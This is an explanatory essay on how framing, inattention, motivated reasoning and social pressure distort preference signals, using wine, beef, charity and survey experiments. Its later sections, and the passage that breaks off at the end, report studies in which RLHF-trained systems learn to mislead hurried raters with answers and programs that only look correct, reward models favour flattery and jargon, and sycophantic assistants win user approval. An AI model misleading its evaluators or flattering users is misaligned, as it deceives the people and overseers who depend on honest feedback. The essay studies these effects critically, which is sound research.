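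Harr, Beyer and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Disclosing Fat Content, Primal Source, and Price on Consumer Evaluation*, served identical beef under labels that were mostly false. About 105 people tasted samples labelled with different fat contents, and similar numbers tasted samples labelled with different prices or cuts. People rated beef labelled "73% lean" as juicier than beef labelled "90% lean", at 71 against 59 on a 100-point scale, but the fat labels made no reliable difference to flavour, overall liking or willingness to buy. The name of the cut had a much larger effect. Beef labelled as ground chuck scored 70 for both overall liking and likelihood of purchase, compared with 59 and 57 for the same beef with no label. A single false description raised a rating and a stated preference in the same people by about the same amount, so the agreement between the two measures was not evidence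 about the meat itself.

Price labels had less predictable effects. Beef labeled with the lowest price and beef labeled with the highest both scored 74 for juiciness, compared with 63 for beef without a label. Having any price label may have mattered more than the price on it.

Framing may change people's opinion of a food without changing what they plan to do. Kühberger reports a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which positive wording had a large effect on attitudes to food (0.82) and almost none on intentions (0.05). If this holds generally, comparing ratings with intentions could expose some framing effects, because ratings would rise while intentions stayed about the same. The ground chuck result is a reason not to rely on this comparison.

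### Framing and feelings

The evidence that framing affects emotional reactions is less direct. In a 2006 brain-scanning experiment, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues gave 20 people a sum such as £50, then let them either keep part of it for certain or gamble to keep all of it. People gambled on 43 per cent of trials when the certain option was worded "keep £20" and on 62 per cent when it was worded "lose £30". Most seemed unaware afterwards that the wording had influenced them.

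The amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, was more active when people went along with the frame than when they resisted it. Many researchers took this as evidence that framing works through feeling, but the activity depended on the combination of wording and decision, so it does not show that "lose" made everyone who read it feel worse. Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, then tested two patients whose amygdalae a rare disease had completely destroyed. Both still showed the framing effect. The sample was small, and the patients' brains may have adapted over a lifetime, but the result is strong evidence that the framing effect does not require the amygdala.

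According to *Neural evidence for description dependent reward processing in the framing effect*, earlier brain scans covered only the moment of decision, but the way rewards are described also affects how the brain processes them. *Noninvasive stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex modulates rationality of human decision-making* reports that using a weak current to excite a region at the front of the brain reduced framing effects, compared with inhibiting it. The paper attributes the reduction to the current weakening people's bias towards negative feelings.

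A simpler method is to ask people how they feel. In *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, Gosling and Moutier (2017) used a similar gambling task and had some of their 48 students rate their feelings just before each choice. Under the loss wording, students who felt more positive were more likely to gamble, but only when the odds of winning were good. In their other experiment, with 96 students, the framing effect also depended on the odds. When the chance of winning was 70 per cent, 79 per cent of students gambled on their first choice under the loss wording and 29 per cent under the gain wording. When the chance was 30 per cent, the shares were 42 and 46 per cent, and the framing effect disappeared. Gosling and Moutier think that looking forward to a win drives the effect. Their data fit this, but feelings and choices could also go together because students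 felt better once they had decided.

### The same wine at two prices

A wine experiment comes closest to testing a shared distortion. *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2008) tested whether a price changes only what people report about a taste or also how the brain responds to it. Twenty volunteers lay in a scanner, sipped cabernet sauvignon through a tube and reported how pleasant each sip was. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity.

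The volunteers believed they were tasting five wines, priced at $5, $10, $35, $45 and $90 a bottle, but there were only three. One appeared at both $5 and $45, another at both $10 and $90, and the third at $35. The researchers disguised their purpose by telling volunteers that the study was about tasting time and flavour, according to *or, at least, wines by their price tags*, NEJM Clinician's summary for doctors.

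People rated the same wine as more pleasant when they thought it cost more. The higher price also increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes that many neuroscientists believe encodes how pleasant an experience is. Because the price affected both signals, an observer who didn't know the prices were false would have seen the brain scans as convincing confirmation of the ratings.

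The brain areas that first process taste did not respond to the price, according to Brain Blogger's *Expensive Wine Just Tastes Better* (2008). This suggested that the price changed how people evaluated the flavour, not the flavour signal itself. When the volunteers tasted the wines again eight weeks later without prices, the differences disappeared. *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception*, Caltech's announcement, says that people then liked the cheapest wine best, but the paper found no differences in that session.

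Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, repeated the experiment with 30 people and gave a clearer idea of the size of the effect. The same wines scored an average of 4.19 when priced at €3 and 5.21 when priced at €18. In a blind tasting a week later, they scored 5.03. Most of the effect came from the low price, which took 0.83 points off the blind score, while the high price added only 0.18. The bias was just as strong when people had to pay for what they drank.

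The scans again showed that brain regions involved in valuation responded to price. Schmidt and colleagues then tested how much of the price's effect on ratings passed through these regions. Activity in three of them statistically accounted for part of the effect, but price still predicted ratings after the analysis controlled for that activity. Unlike in the original study, the insula, which includes the primary taste cortex, also responded to price, so it is unclear whether price affects the earliest stages of tasting.

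The brain scan is not hard evidence of what the volunteers felt. Antonio Rangel, one of the original researchers, told Caltech that the only hard finding was the extra activity in the area. He found it hard to believe that the experience itself had not changed, but he had no hard evidence that it had. Schmidt and colleagues give a general reason for caution, which is that the same region can be active in different tasks for different psychological reasons.

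The scan is also hard to use as a separate signal, since neuroscientists link the orbitofrontal cortex to pleasure largely because its activity rises and falls with the pleasure people report. *What Can the Brain Teach Us about Winemaking?* fits this pattern. It compared brain scans of people drinking wines of higher and lower alcohol content, matched for pleasantness, and found no difference in that area, although other regions did respond differently. If researchers use ratings to calibrate the brain measure, some errors in the ratings carry over into how they interpret it. The scan is good evidence that the price changed more than what people were willing to say, but it is weaker evidence about an emotional reaction than a measure validated without asking people how they felt.

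The expensive label may have made the wine more enjoyable, and if so, it is debatable whether the extra pleasure is an error. The extra pleasure would still mislead a shop that wanted to know which wine people would enjoy from an unmarked bottle.

Labels also affect what people say they would pay. In *Music Influences Hedonic and Taste Ratings in Beer*, people offered an average of €3.21 for a beer from a labelled bottle and €2.93 for the same beer from an unlabelled one. Tasting the beer did not significantly change their offers, whereas in the beef experiment experience weakened the label's effect. *Information Drives Sensory Perception and Willingness-to-Pay for Partially Dealcoholized Wine*, an Italian experiment from 2026, found that information about a wine raised willingness to pay and ratings of the wine's look, smell and overall quality, but not ratings of its taste. The groups differed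 in how often they drank wine, so the information may not explain the whole difference, but the results suggest that taste ratings are harder to change than ratings of appearance or overall quality.

### Features and options that people miss

Framing affects choices through what people are shown, but people can also overlook relevant information when nothing they are shown is misleading. The clearest field evidence is in *Salience and Taxation* by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft (2009). American shops usually display prices without sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. For three weeks in 2006, the economists added tags showing the full price, including a tax of 7.375 per cent, to cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket.

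The tags made the full price easier to see but did not change what people paid. Sales of these products still fell by about 8 per cent compared with similar products and with other shops. Ignorance of the tax is not a good explanation, because most customers knew which goods were taxable when the researchers asked them. They did not use that knowledge when choosing. Shoppers might also have reacted to the novelty of the tags, but the paper's second line of evidence avoids this problem. Across American states, drinking fell more after increases in alcohol taxes included in the displayed price than after increases in taxes added at the till.

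An analyst who inferred preferences from the ordinary sales would have concluded that customers valued the cosmetics more than they did. A satisfaction survey might well have led to the same conclusion, since a shopper who overlooked the tax at the shelf could overlook it again when answering. However, Chetty, Looney and Kroft measured only purchases, so the point about surveys is a plausible guess.

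Stated preferences can have a similar problem. In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues asked different groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer barely changed with the number of birds saved. It was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. One interpretation is that people pictured a single bird covered in oil and priced their reaction to it, without considering the number. Economists who defend such surveys reply that in many others people do offer more for larger benefits, and that a poorly designed questionnaire can lead people to ignore quantity when a better one would not. The bird survey is therefore evidence that people can ignore quantity, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

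Christopher Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, produced the same neglect with ice cream. Some people saw 8 ounces in a cup that could hold 10, and others saw 7 ounces heaped above the rim of a 5-ounce cup. People offered $2.26 for the smaller serving and $1.66 for the larger one, but those who saw both side by side offered more for the larger. Without a comparison, it is easier to tell whether a cup is overflowing than to judge what an ounce is worth, so people who saw only one serving relied on how full the cup was. Their ratings of the serving, or their facial expressions as it arrived, might have shown the same mistaken preference.

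People may also miss an entire option. If Ruth bought light roast without considering the dark roast that was also available, her choice doesn't show that she likes light at least as much, as the usual way of inferring preference from choice assumes. *Revealed Attention*, by Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay (2012), addresses this problem with a model in which a person notices some of the available options and picks the best of those. The only restriction is that removing an option the person had not noticed leaves the set of noticed options unchanged.

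This small assumption is enough to recover some preferences. Suppose the shop offers light, dark and decaf, and Ruth buys light. The shop then stops selling dark, and she buys decaf instead. Losing an option she had not noticed could not have changed her choice, so she must have noticed dark. Since she noticed it and still bought light, she prefers light to dark. The evidence for this preference is her switch to decaf, which looks irrational because light was available throughout.

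If she had gone on buying light, we could not infer from the model whether she preferred light or dark, because she may have considered the dark and rejected it, or walked past it every week without noticing it. Under these assumptions, someone whose choices are consistent in the ordinary sense, never changing when a rejected option disappears, reveals no preferences at all. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards, an observer needs outside knowledge, in this case about attention, such as where the person looked or which options they can recall.

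### People who rate AI answers

Both problems arise when people rate an AI system's answer. Its length, layout and tone can affect the rating, and raters have limited time to check whether it is true.

Length has the best-documented association with preference. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. In 2024 its operators added a statistical correction for style, which estimated how well length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, predicted the votes. Length was by far the strongest predictor. Some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the corrected ranking, and several larger ones rose. The correction can remove too much, because a longer answer is sometimes better for the content it adds. Voting data cannot show how much of the preference for length comes from that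 added content.

Citations seem to sway users much as a high price sways wine drinkers. Mihran Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots that search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims next to them. Citations are easy to notice, but checking one means opening the page and reading it, and users seem to have favored answers that looked well sourced.

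People can miss errors in a confidently written answer even when they are looking for them. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles, and found that raters noticed fewer factual errors when the style was assertive. Many rating forms have separate scores for accuracy, clarity and overall quality, but if an assertive tone raises all three, their agreement adds little evidence that the answer is good.

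Training on such judgements can make the errors harder to find. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an AI system had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the system's answers won more approval but were correct no more often. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. Some of the programs the trained system wrote passed the simple tests a hurried evaluator would try but failed others. More time might have helped, but a company that collects thumbs-up clicks sets no minimum time for rating.

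Some biases in trained systems don't come from human raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) examined five features of answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, these features correlated weakly and negatively with people's preferences (−0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (0.36). So a reward model can favour features that the average rater slightly dislikes. If a chatbot drifts towards jargon, an investigator should check the human labels before concluding that people preferred it.

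Answer order is easier to deal with, because a developer can show each answer first half the time. Its effect is clearest for AI judges, which now do much of this rating. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) swapped the positions of two answers and found that GPT-4, then the leading model, gave the same verdict only about 65 per cent of the time. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring one system on average, but each comparison remains unreliable. Developers can't randomise length or tone in the same way, because they are part of the answer itself.

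### Where each effect appears and how to notice it

| Effect | Choices | Stated preferences | Ratings | Emotional reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss wording | Yes, for gambles and the disease problem | Yes, if hypothetical choices count | No evidence here | Linked to brain activity and reported feelings, cause unclear |
| "Lean" or "fat" wording | No evidence here | Mixed, with higher likelihood of purchase in one early study | Yes, less after tasting | No evidence here |
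| False price | No evidence here | Weak evidence, from beef | Yes, for wine | Brain activity only |
| Name or product information | No evidence here | Yes, for beef, beer and wine | Yes, for beef and partly for wine | No evidence here |
| Overlooked tax | Yes | No evidence here | No evidence here | No evidence here |
| Neglected quantity | No evidence here | Yes, in some surveys | No evidence here | No evidence here |
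| Length or citations in AI answers | Yes, but partly correlational | No evidence here | No evidence here | No evidence here |
| Hard-to-spot errors in AI answers | No evidence here | No evidence here | Yes, for judgements of accuracy | No evidence here |

(Votes between two AI answers count as choices, and scores or verdicts on a single answer count as ratings.)

No row has firm evidence in all four columns, and the evidence is weakest in the emotional column. The wine and beef experiments are the most informative because they changed two signals at once. The empty cells mostly reflect what researchers chose to measure, so they are no reason to assume that a signal is free of distortion.

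An investigator can start by looking for a description that all the signals shared. If customers ordered, rated and discussed a coffee with the same bag in front of them, the bag could explain why the signals agree. This is more likely if the preference is strong before people try the product and fades with experience, or if it disappears when they see both wordings together. In an experiment by the political scientist James Druckman, which Kühberger describes, the framing effect vanished when the certain option mentioned both the 200 people saved and the 400 who would die. Some investigators instead look for people whose answers stay the same under either wording and treat those answers as the real preference, but this requires further assumptions about everyone else.

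Inattention shows when something that should matter makes no difference. For example, people may offer the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, or customers may keep buying after a fee rises but complain when they notice it on a bill. With AI answers, it helps to compare the time raters spend with the time checking would take. If a program needs twenty minutes of testing and the median rater approves it after two, a high approval rate is mainly evidence of how the program looks.

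## Check for the wish to believe and the wish to look good

People who have seen an option clearly can still give misleading signals about it, because they want a particular answer to be true or want others to approve of them. Ruth has both reasons to favour light roast, since her expensive grinder encourages motivated reasoning and her colleagues' disdain for dark roast encourages social desirability bias. A plainer label on the bag would not help with either. Ordering privately at home would help with the social desirability bias, because her colleagues could not see what she picks, but it would not help with the motivated reasoning.

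### How a wanted conclusion steers reasoning

In the 1970s many psychologists doubted that wishes affect reasoning. When an experiment seemed to show people believing what suited them, critics replied that the participants might just be relying on their prior beliefs. For example, a student who has always done well has reason to distrust a test she fails. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, answered these critics by reviewing the evidence and proposing a mechanism.

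In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and sometimes combine these into new beliefs. They feel objective because they don't realise that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind. If they can't find enough support, they give up the conclusion.

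Some of the best evidence for the memory search comes from experiments that led students to see either introversion or extraversion as desirable. Students led to see introversion as desirable recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster. A related experiment tested people already known to be introverts or extraverts. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted when they believed extraversion was beneficial, but the effect was limited, since the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did.

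The same bias can affect the facts that an investigator uses as a check. People led to believe that caffeine was bad for them reported consuming less of it recently than people led to believe it was good for them. If a company asks customers how much they like coffee and how much they drank last week, the same wish may bias both answers.

Wishes also change how much evidence people demand. In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was a serious health risk for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Consumption made no difference among men, or among women when the article described the risks as mild. Prior beliefs do not explain this pattern well, because men presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine, yet only the women threatened by the article doubted it. In a later experiment, readers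 who found a study's conclusion threatening listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated the methods as less sound. They could still tell the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones, so they had evidently read it carefully but judged it harshly.

Asking people to think carefully may therefore not help. Several ordinary errors shrink when people know they will have to justify their judgements, but only if they know this before they see the information. Kunda suspected that a person who wants a particular answer may put the extra effort into arguing for it, though nobody had properly tested this as of 1990. If so, asking Ruth to think hard about her next order might only lead her to defend light roast more elaborately.

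### How wishes reach choices, ratings and feelings

People can make excuses even when choosing with real money, though such choices are often treated as stronger evidence than words. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) asked 100 students to choose repeatedly between payments to themselves and payments to the American Red Cross. Exley first found the donation that each student valued as much as $10 for themselves. If this was $20, the student then considered a lottery with a 95 per cent chance of giving the charity $20 and a 5 per cent chance of giving it nothing.

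When the alternative to the lottery was a certain sum for the charity, the student could not gain either way, and the 5 per cent risk reduced the value students placed on the lottery by 8 per cent on average. When the alternative was cash for the student, the same risk reduced the lottery's value by 32 per cent. A typical student would have given up the charity's lottery for about $6.80 in cash, although their attitude to the risk when they had nothing to gain implied a price of about $9.20.

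A general dislike of risky donations cannot explain this, because students responded to risk in almost the same way for themselves and for the charity when the two were not in competition. A 50 per cent risk cut the value of either lottery by about half. When the two competed, the same risk cut the value of the charity's lottery by 60 per cent and their own by only 40 per cent. Both shifts favoured keeping the money for themselves. According to Villeval, people use ambiguity, where the odds are unclear, as an excuse about as much as known risks.

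An analyst who saw only the choices between charity and cash would conclude that donors care a great deal about waste. Donors might well say the same in a questionnaire, since people who have persuaded themselves that a charity is too risky would presumably report that belief. Exley did not test this, but an excuse could make choices and stated preferences agree in this way.

People can also make an excuse by avoiding information. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, had people choose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. In the plain version, one option paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and the other paid both of them $5. About a quarter of choosers took the $6. In another version, choosers could see their own payments but had to click a button to learn the stranger's. Clicking was free, but more than four in ten did not click. Among those who faced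 the same payments as in the plain version, nearly two-thirds took the $6.

It is debatable which version better measures how much people care about fairness. The hidden payments may have given fair-minded people an excuse to be selfish, or the plain version may have pressured selfish people to look fair. The paper's title refers to "an illusory preference for fairness", which favours the second reading. Either way, the stranger's interests were the same in both versions, but the hidden payments made it easier for the chooser to avoid thinking about them.

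Experiments on liking show a similar effect on ratings. In one that Kunda describes, people watched a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They liked their expected date better than the other two and rated that person's personality more favourably. In another, white men who expected to date a white woman learned only a few uninformative facts about her, such as her tastes in food and colours, and the expectation did not raise their ratings. Kunda attributes this to the men having too little information to justify higher ratings. If this is right, wishes should distort ratings most for options with many features to emphasise, such as a long answer from a chatbot.

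The evidence on emotional reactions is less direct. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith persuaded people to describe a boring task as enjoyable. They later rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with −0.45 for people who had not described it that way. Later researchers found that such changes depend on physical arousal and that a tranquilliser prevented them. This suggests that discomfort about having acted foolishly helps raise the ratings, so the feeling and the rating are not independent signals. It doesn't show that people came to enjoy the task. Ruth's relief that the grinder was a good buy could similarly be mistaken for pleasure in the coffee, but that is a guess.

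Asking other people may not help either. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, an essay on strategic ignorance, points out that people hold a biased belief much more easily when their peers share it. If everyone in Ruth's office has bought the same grinder, their opinions add little to hers.

### Other people's approval and one's own

Exley's students made their choices anonymously, so they were not making excuses to impress anyone who could identify them. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) repeated the hidden-payment experiment under double-blind conditions, so that even the experimenters could not connect a choice with a person. It confirmed the original finding, so people evidently still excuse their choices when those choices are hidden from others.

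A distinction that the psychologist Delroy Paulhus drew in 1984 helps to explain why. *Impression management* is an attempt to look good to other people, and *self-deception* is an honestly held but flattering view of oneself. Both make answers more socially desirable. Impression management depends on an audience, so it should disappear when people believe nobody can connect them with their answers. Self-deception should remain, because people believe the flattering answers they give. Paulhus found that when people answered publicly instead of anonymously, their scores rose more on a measure of impression management than on a measure of self-deception.

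Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, expect bias only if a person has an audience in mind, believes that this audience could learn or guess the answer, believes that it prefers a particular answer, and expects bad consequences for giving a different one. They call the result sensitivity bias, a broader term than social desirability bias, because the consequences may be a fine or a prison sentence as well as embarrassment. Ruth's orders in the office meet all four conditions. Her orders at home fail the second, unless the audience she has in mind is herself, because she always knows her own answer.

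Stated answers have the longest record of this kind of bias. Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan's 2007 review, *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, found that people report more drug use and other sensitive behaviour when they fill in a questionnaire themselves than when an interviewer asks. Blair and colleagues cite its estimate that 30 to 70 per cent of people with clinically confirmed drug use under-report it. Surveys also overstate voting. In 1952, 74 per cent of respondents to an American election survey said they had voted, but official turnout was 63 per cent. The gap is not all due to a wish to look good, because some respondents may have misremembered and some non-voters probably declined to take the survey.

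Real choices shift as well. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012) ran a door-to-door fundraising campaign around Chicago for two charities, a local children's hospital and a research centre in another state. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the door the day before with the hour of the fundraiser's visit. A third group got a flyer that also had a box to tick if they did not want a visit.

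If people gave only because they wanted to, a warning should not have made them less likely to open the door, but the flyer reduced the share of households that did so by 9 to 25 per cent. Overall giving did not fall when the flyer had no box, but it fell by 28 to 42 per cent when it had one. Most of the lost donations were smaller than $10, which suggests that larger donors were more often giving because they wanted to. From these results and a related experiment, the economists estimated that refusing a fundraiser in person felt as bad as losing $3.80 if the fundraiser was collecting for the hospital, and $1.40 if for the research centre. They concluded that the campaign left the average household it approached worse off.

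Displayed emotion also depends on the audience. In 1991 Alan Fridlund measured activity in people's smiling muscles as they watched a pleasant video. They smiled least when alone, more when they believed a friend was watching the same video elsewhere, and most when the friend was beside them, but they did not report feeling any happier. They may have smiled to share the moment rather than to win approval, so a 1986 experiment by Pamela Cole is more relevant here. Young girls who were given a disappointing prize tended to smile while the adult who gave it to them was present and to show their disappointment once they were alone. Someone who judged the prize by the girls' smiles would have overestimated how much they liked it.

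A householder who gives a fundraiser $5, praises the children's hospital and smiles has produced three signals for the same person. They may all be sincere, but they would look much the same if the householder mainly wanted to avoid an awkward refusal. If the householder filled in a private questionnaire the next day, the fundraiser would be gone, but the householder would still want to be the kind of person who gives to a children's hospital.

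### Hiding individual answers in a list

A list experiment gives people privacy without requiring them to trust a promise of anonymity. Suppose the coffee company suspects that office workers hide a taste for dark roast. It randomly splits 2,000 of them into two groups of 1,000. It gives the first group four harmless statements, such as "I own a grinder" and "I take sugar", and asks how many are true of them, but not which ones. The second group gets the same question with a fifth statement added, "I prefer dark roast to light".

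Suppose people with the short list report an average of 1.90 true statements, and people with the long list report 2.25. Because the company divided the workers at random, the harmless statements should contribute about 1.90 in both groups. The remaining 0.35 comes from the added statement, so about 35 per cent of these workers prefer dark roast. The company doesn't learn any particular worker's preference unless someone with the long list answers "none" or "five". Designers make such answers rare by mixing statements true of most people with statements true of few.

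Now suppose the company asks another 2,000 workers directly, and only 25 per cent say they prefer dark roast. The direct question seems to miss ten percentage points, but the list estimate is very imprecise. Blair and colleagues give its variance as

[*p*(1 − *p*) + 4*v* + 4*c*] / (*N* − 1),

where *p* is the true share of people with the preference, *v* is the variance of the harmless count, *c* is the covariance between that count and the preference, and *N* is the number of people. In the experiments they reviewed, *v* averaged 0.75 and *c* averaged 0.025. With *p* at 0.35 and *N* at 2,000, the standard error is about 4.1 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the direct question. Most of this noise comes from the harmless statements.

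The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 27 to 43 per cent for the list estimate and from about 2 to 18 points for the ten-point gap. Two surveys of this size would detect a real ten-point gap only about two times in three. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment typically has about 14 times the variance of a direct question, so it would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. If the bias in direct answers is small, the direct estimate will usually be closer to the truth than the unbiased but noisier list estimate. The list becomes the better choice once the bias exceeds about 3.9 points with 2,000 people, or about 5.6 points with 1,000.

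The method also can't show whether Ruth herself prefers dark roast, because it only estimates how common a preference is in a group. It works only if people count honestly and the added statement doesn't change how they answer the others. And it hides answers only from other people, so a worker who has sincerely convinced herself that she likes light roast will still leave dark roast out of her count. The list and the direct question will then contain the same error.

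Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments on topics where researchers had expected bias, and compared each with a direct question. *Errata*, a later note, corrects several figures in the paper's text but none of its conclusions. A negative number in the table means that fewer people admitted to something when asked directly than the list experiment indicated.

| Topic | Expected bias | Average gap in percentage points | 95% interval | Experiments |
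|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Under-reporting | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voting | Over-reporting | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Under-reporting | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Under-reporting | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian government | Under-reporting | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Support for an authoritarian government | Over-reporting | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
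| All topics | Under-reporting | −4 | −5 to −2 | 196 |
| All topics | Over-reporting | +12 | +8 to +15 | 68 |

The bias is usually smaller than ten points, and the near-zero results for prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues. The largest average bias comes from authoritarian countries, where people may fear punishment more than disapproval. The bias also depends on the exact question. In Kenya, for example, people admitted receiving money from a politician about as often when asked directly as in the list experiment, but were much less willing to admit directly that the money had influenced their vote.

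These averages are only partly reassuring. The list experiments were often small, and for 98 of the 264 a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth. The bias also varies between settings. For questions about support for authoritarian governments, Blair and colleagues estimate that the middle half of true biases lies between about 4.5 and 24 points. Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out. If half of a company's customers work with people who despise dark roast and half with people who despise light roast, the average bias may be zero even though every customer is under pressure to answer a certain way. Results about votes and prejudice also don't transfer easily to products, where an unpopular answer usually has milder consequences.

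### When people judge an AI assistant

Both motives can distort ratings of AI systems. Users often ask for advice about their own conduct, and they have an interest in hearing that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three versions of the same model. One version affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Participants talked to the versions in random order, without descriptive labels, and then chose which one they would most like to keep talking to.

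People chose the sycophantic version 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had no preference. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said that theirs had given the most objective advice. The usefulness of the sycophantic advice therefore does not explain why people preferred it, though this does not mean that they thought the advice was poor.

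In a longer experiment in the same paper, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no AI. Those with an assistant discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. People with the sycophantic version rated the conversations as more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice than people with the neutral or challenging version. With the choices from the other experiment included, all four kinds of signal favoured the sycophantic assistant, but their agreement alone does not prove that it was better.

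However, the researchers had chosen topics in which the user was considering or had already done something questionable, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. People in such situations want a particular conclusion, and an assistant that supplies arguments for it spares them part of the process Kunda describes, the search through memory for a justification. Someone who welcomes the conclusion may then judge the argument sound, rate the answer helpful, feel relieved and intend to follow it, all for the same reason.

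Another recent experiment had similar results. Hall and Hart (2026), published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them or a popular chatbot with its normal settings. The results here come from Lee's (2026) Korean blog post *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose AI that agrees"). People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more deeply. The popular chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one.

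The signals conflicted here because the researchers asked about learning as well as enjoyment. A company that had measured only liking, enjoyment and intention to return would have found that all three favoured validation, and would have seen no drawback. But people's sense of having learned something is also a self-report, and long replies don't prove good thinking. As Lee notes, the experiment did not test whether anyone made a better decision, and it covered only one conversation on one kind of problem.

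The same wish can bias reward models. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that both human raters and the reward models trained on their choices tended to favor answers that matched the user's views, and sometimes favored a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

Impression management is probably a smaller problem when users rate a chatbot in private, because most of them have no human audience in mind, but it may still occur. In experiments published in 1999, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer more favourably when it asked for the rating itself than when they answered on another computer or on paper. The participants denied having been polite to it. A chatbot that asks users whether its answer helped may get slightly better ratings for the same reason. Paid raters do have a human audience, the company that pays them, and may choose the answers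 they think it wants.

Self-deception is harder to rule out. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people rated the support they had received from the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. The largest difference was in esteem support (validation and recognition of a person's strengths), with a standardised difference of 0.73. Emotional support differed by 0.54, and practical information by a negligible 0.07. If part of the sycophantic assistant's appeal is that it lets people think well of themselves, making the ratings anonymous won't reduce that appeal's effect on them.

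A serious objection to all of this is that wanting to be understood is a preference like any other. People go to friends for comfort as well as information, and nobody calls that a bias. The 500 people in the choice experiment had tried the alternatives, and many said openly that feeling understood was their reason. Lee similarly argues that a chatbot that begins with objections may be accurate but cruel to someone who has had a hard day. On this view, the signals agreed because they were right, and an observer is wrong to assume that getting good advice is the only proper use of an assistant.

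The reply explains the choices and the improved mood well, but is less convincing about the intention to follow the advice. Someone who wants only comfort can enjoy the conversation and ignore the recommendation, yet people were more willing to act on the sycophantic assistant's advice. They may have taken its apparent understanding as a sign that the advice suited their situation. Real understanding would be a good reason to follow advice, but the researchers had instructed this assistant to agree whatever the problem was. Such a mistake may matter, since other experiments have found that sycophantic assistants can change users' judgements.

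People's stated preferences also complicate the reply. The 228 people Ibrahim and colleagues asked rated emotional and esteem support as much more important from someone close to them than from an AI system. They might still accept such support from an AI, and they may not have known how much they would like it until they tried it. But their stated preferences supported the sycophantic assistant less than their choices did.

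Whether the 54.6 per cent reflects a preference or a distortion therefore depends partly on what someone wants to learn from it. It is fairly good evidence of which assistant people enjoy talking to, but poor evidence of whose advice they would want to rely on. It would help to know whether people would still choose the sycophantic assistant if they knew it had been instructed to agree with them. If they did, the wish to feel understood would look like a real preference; otherwise, they had probably mistaken agreement for understanding. Ibrahim and colleagues leave the effect of such disclosure to future research.

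## Check whether the system has influenced the people it learns from

Framing, inattention, wishful thinking and fear of disapproval can distort preference signals whether or not anyone is learning from them. When a system influences the people it learns from, the learner itself causes the distortion. This distortion can also grow with training, because rewarding a learner for approval reinforces whatever produces approval. The words "award-winning" on Ruth's bag of light roast probably bias her about as much in June as in January. But if the subscription sends her whatever she last rated highly, and she comes to like whatever it sends, the bias can grow every month.

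If the system is influencing the people it learns from, collecting more data can make its estimate more precise but less accurate, because the later data comes from people the system has had longer to change. With a fixed distortion, extra data would leave the error unchanged.

### How training enlarges a small bias

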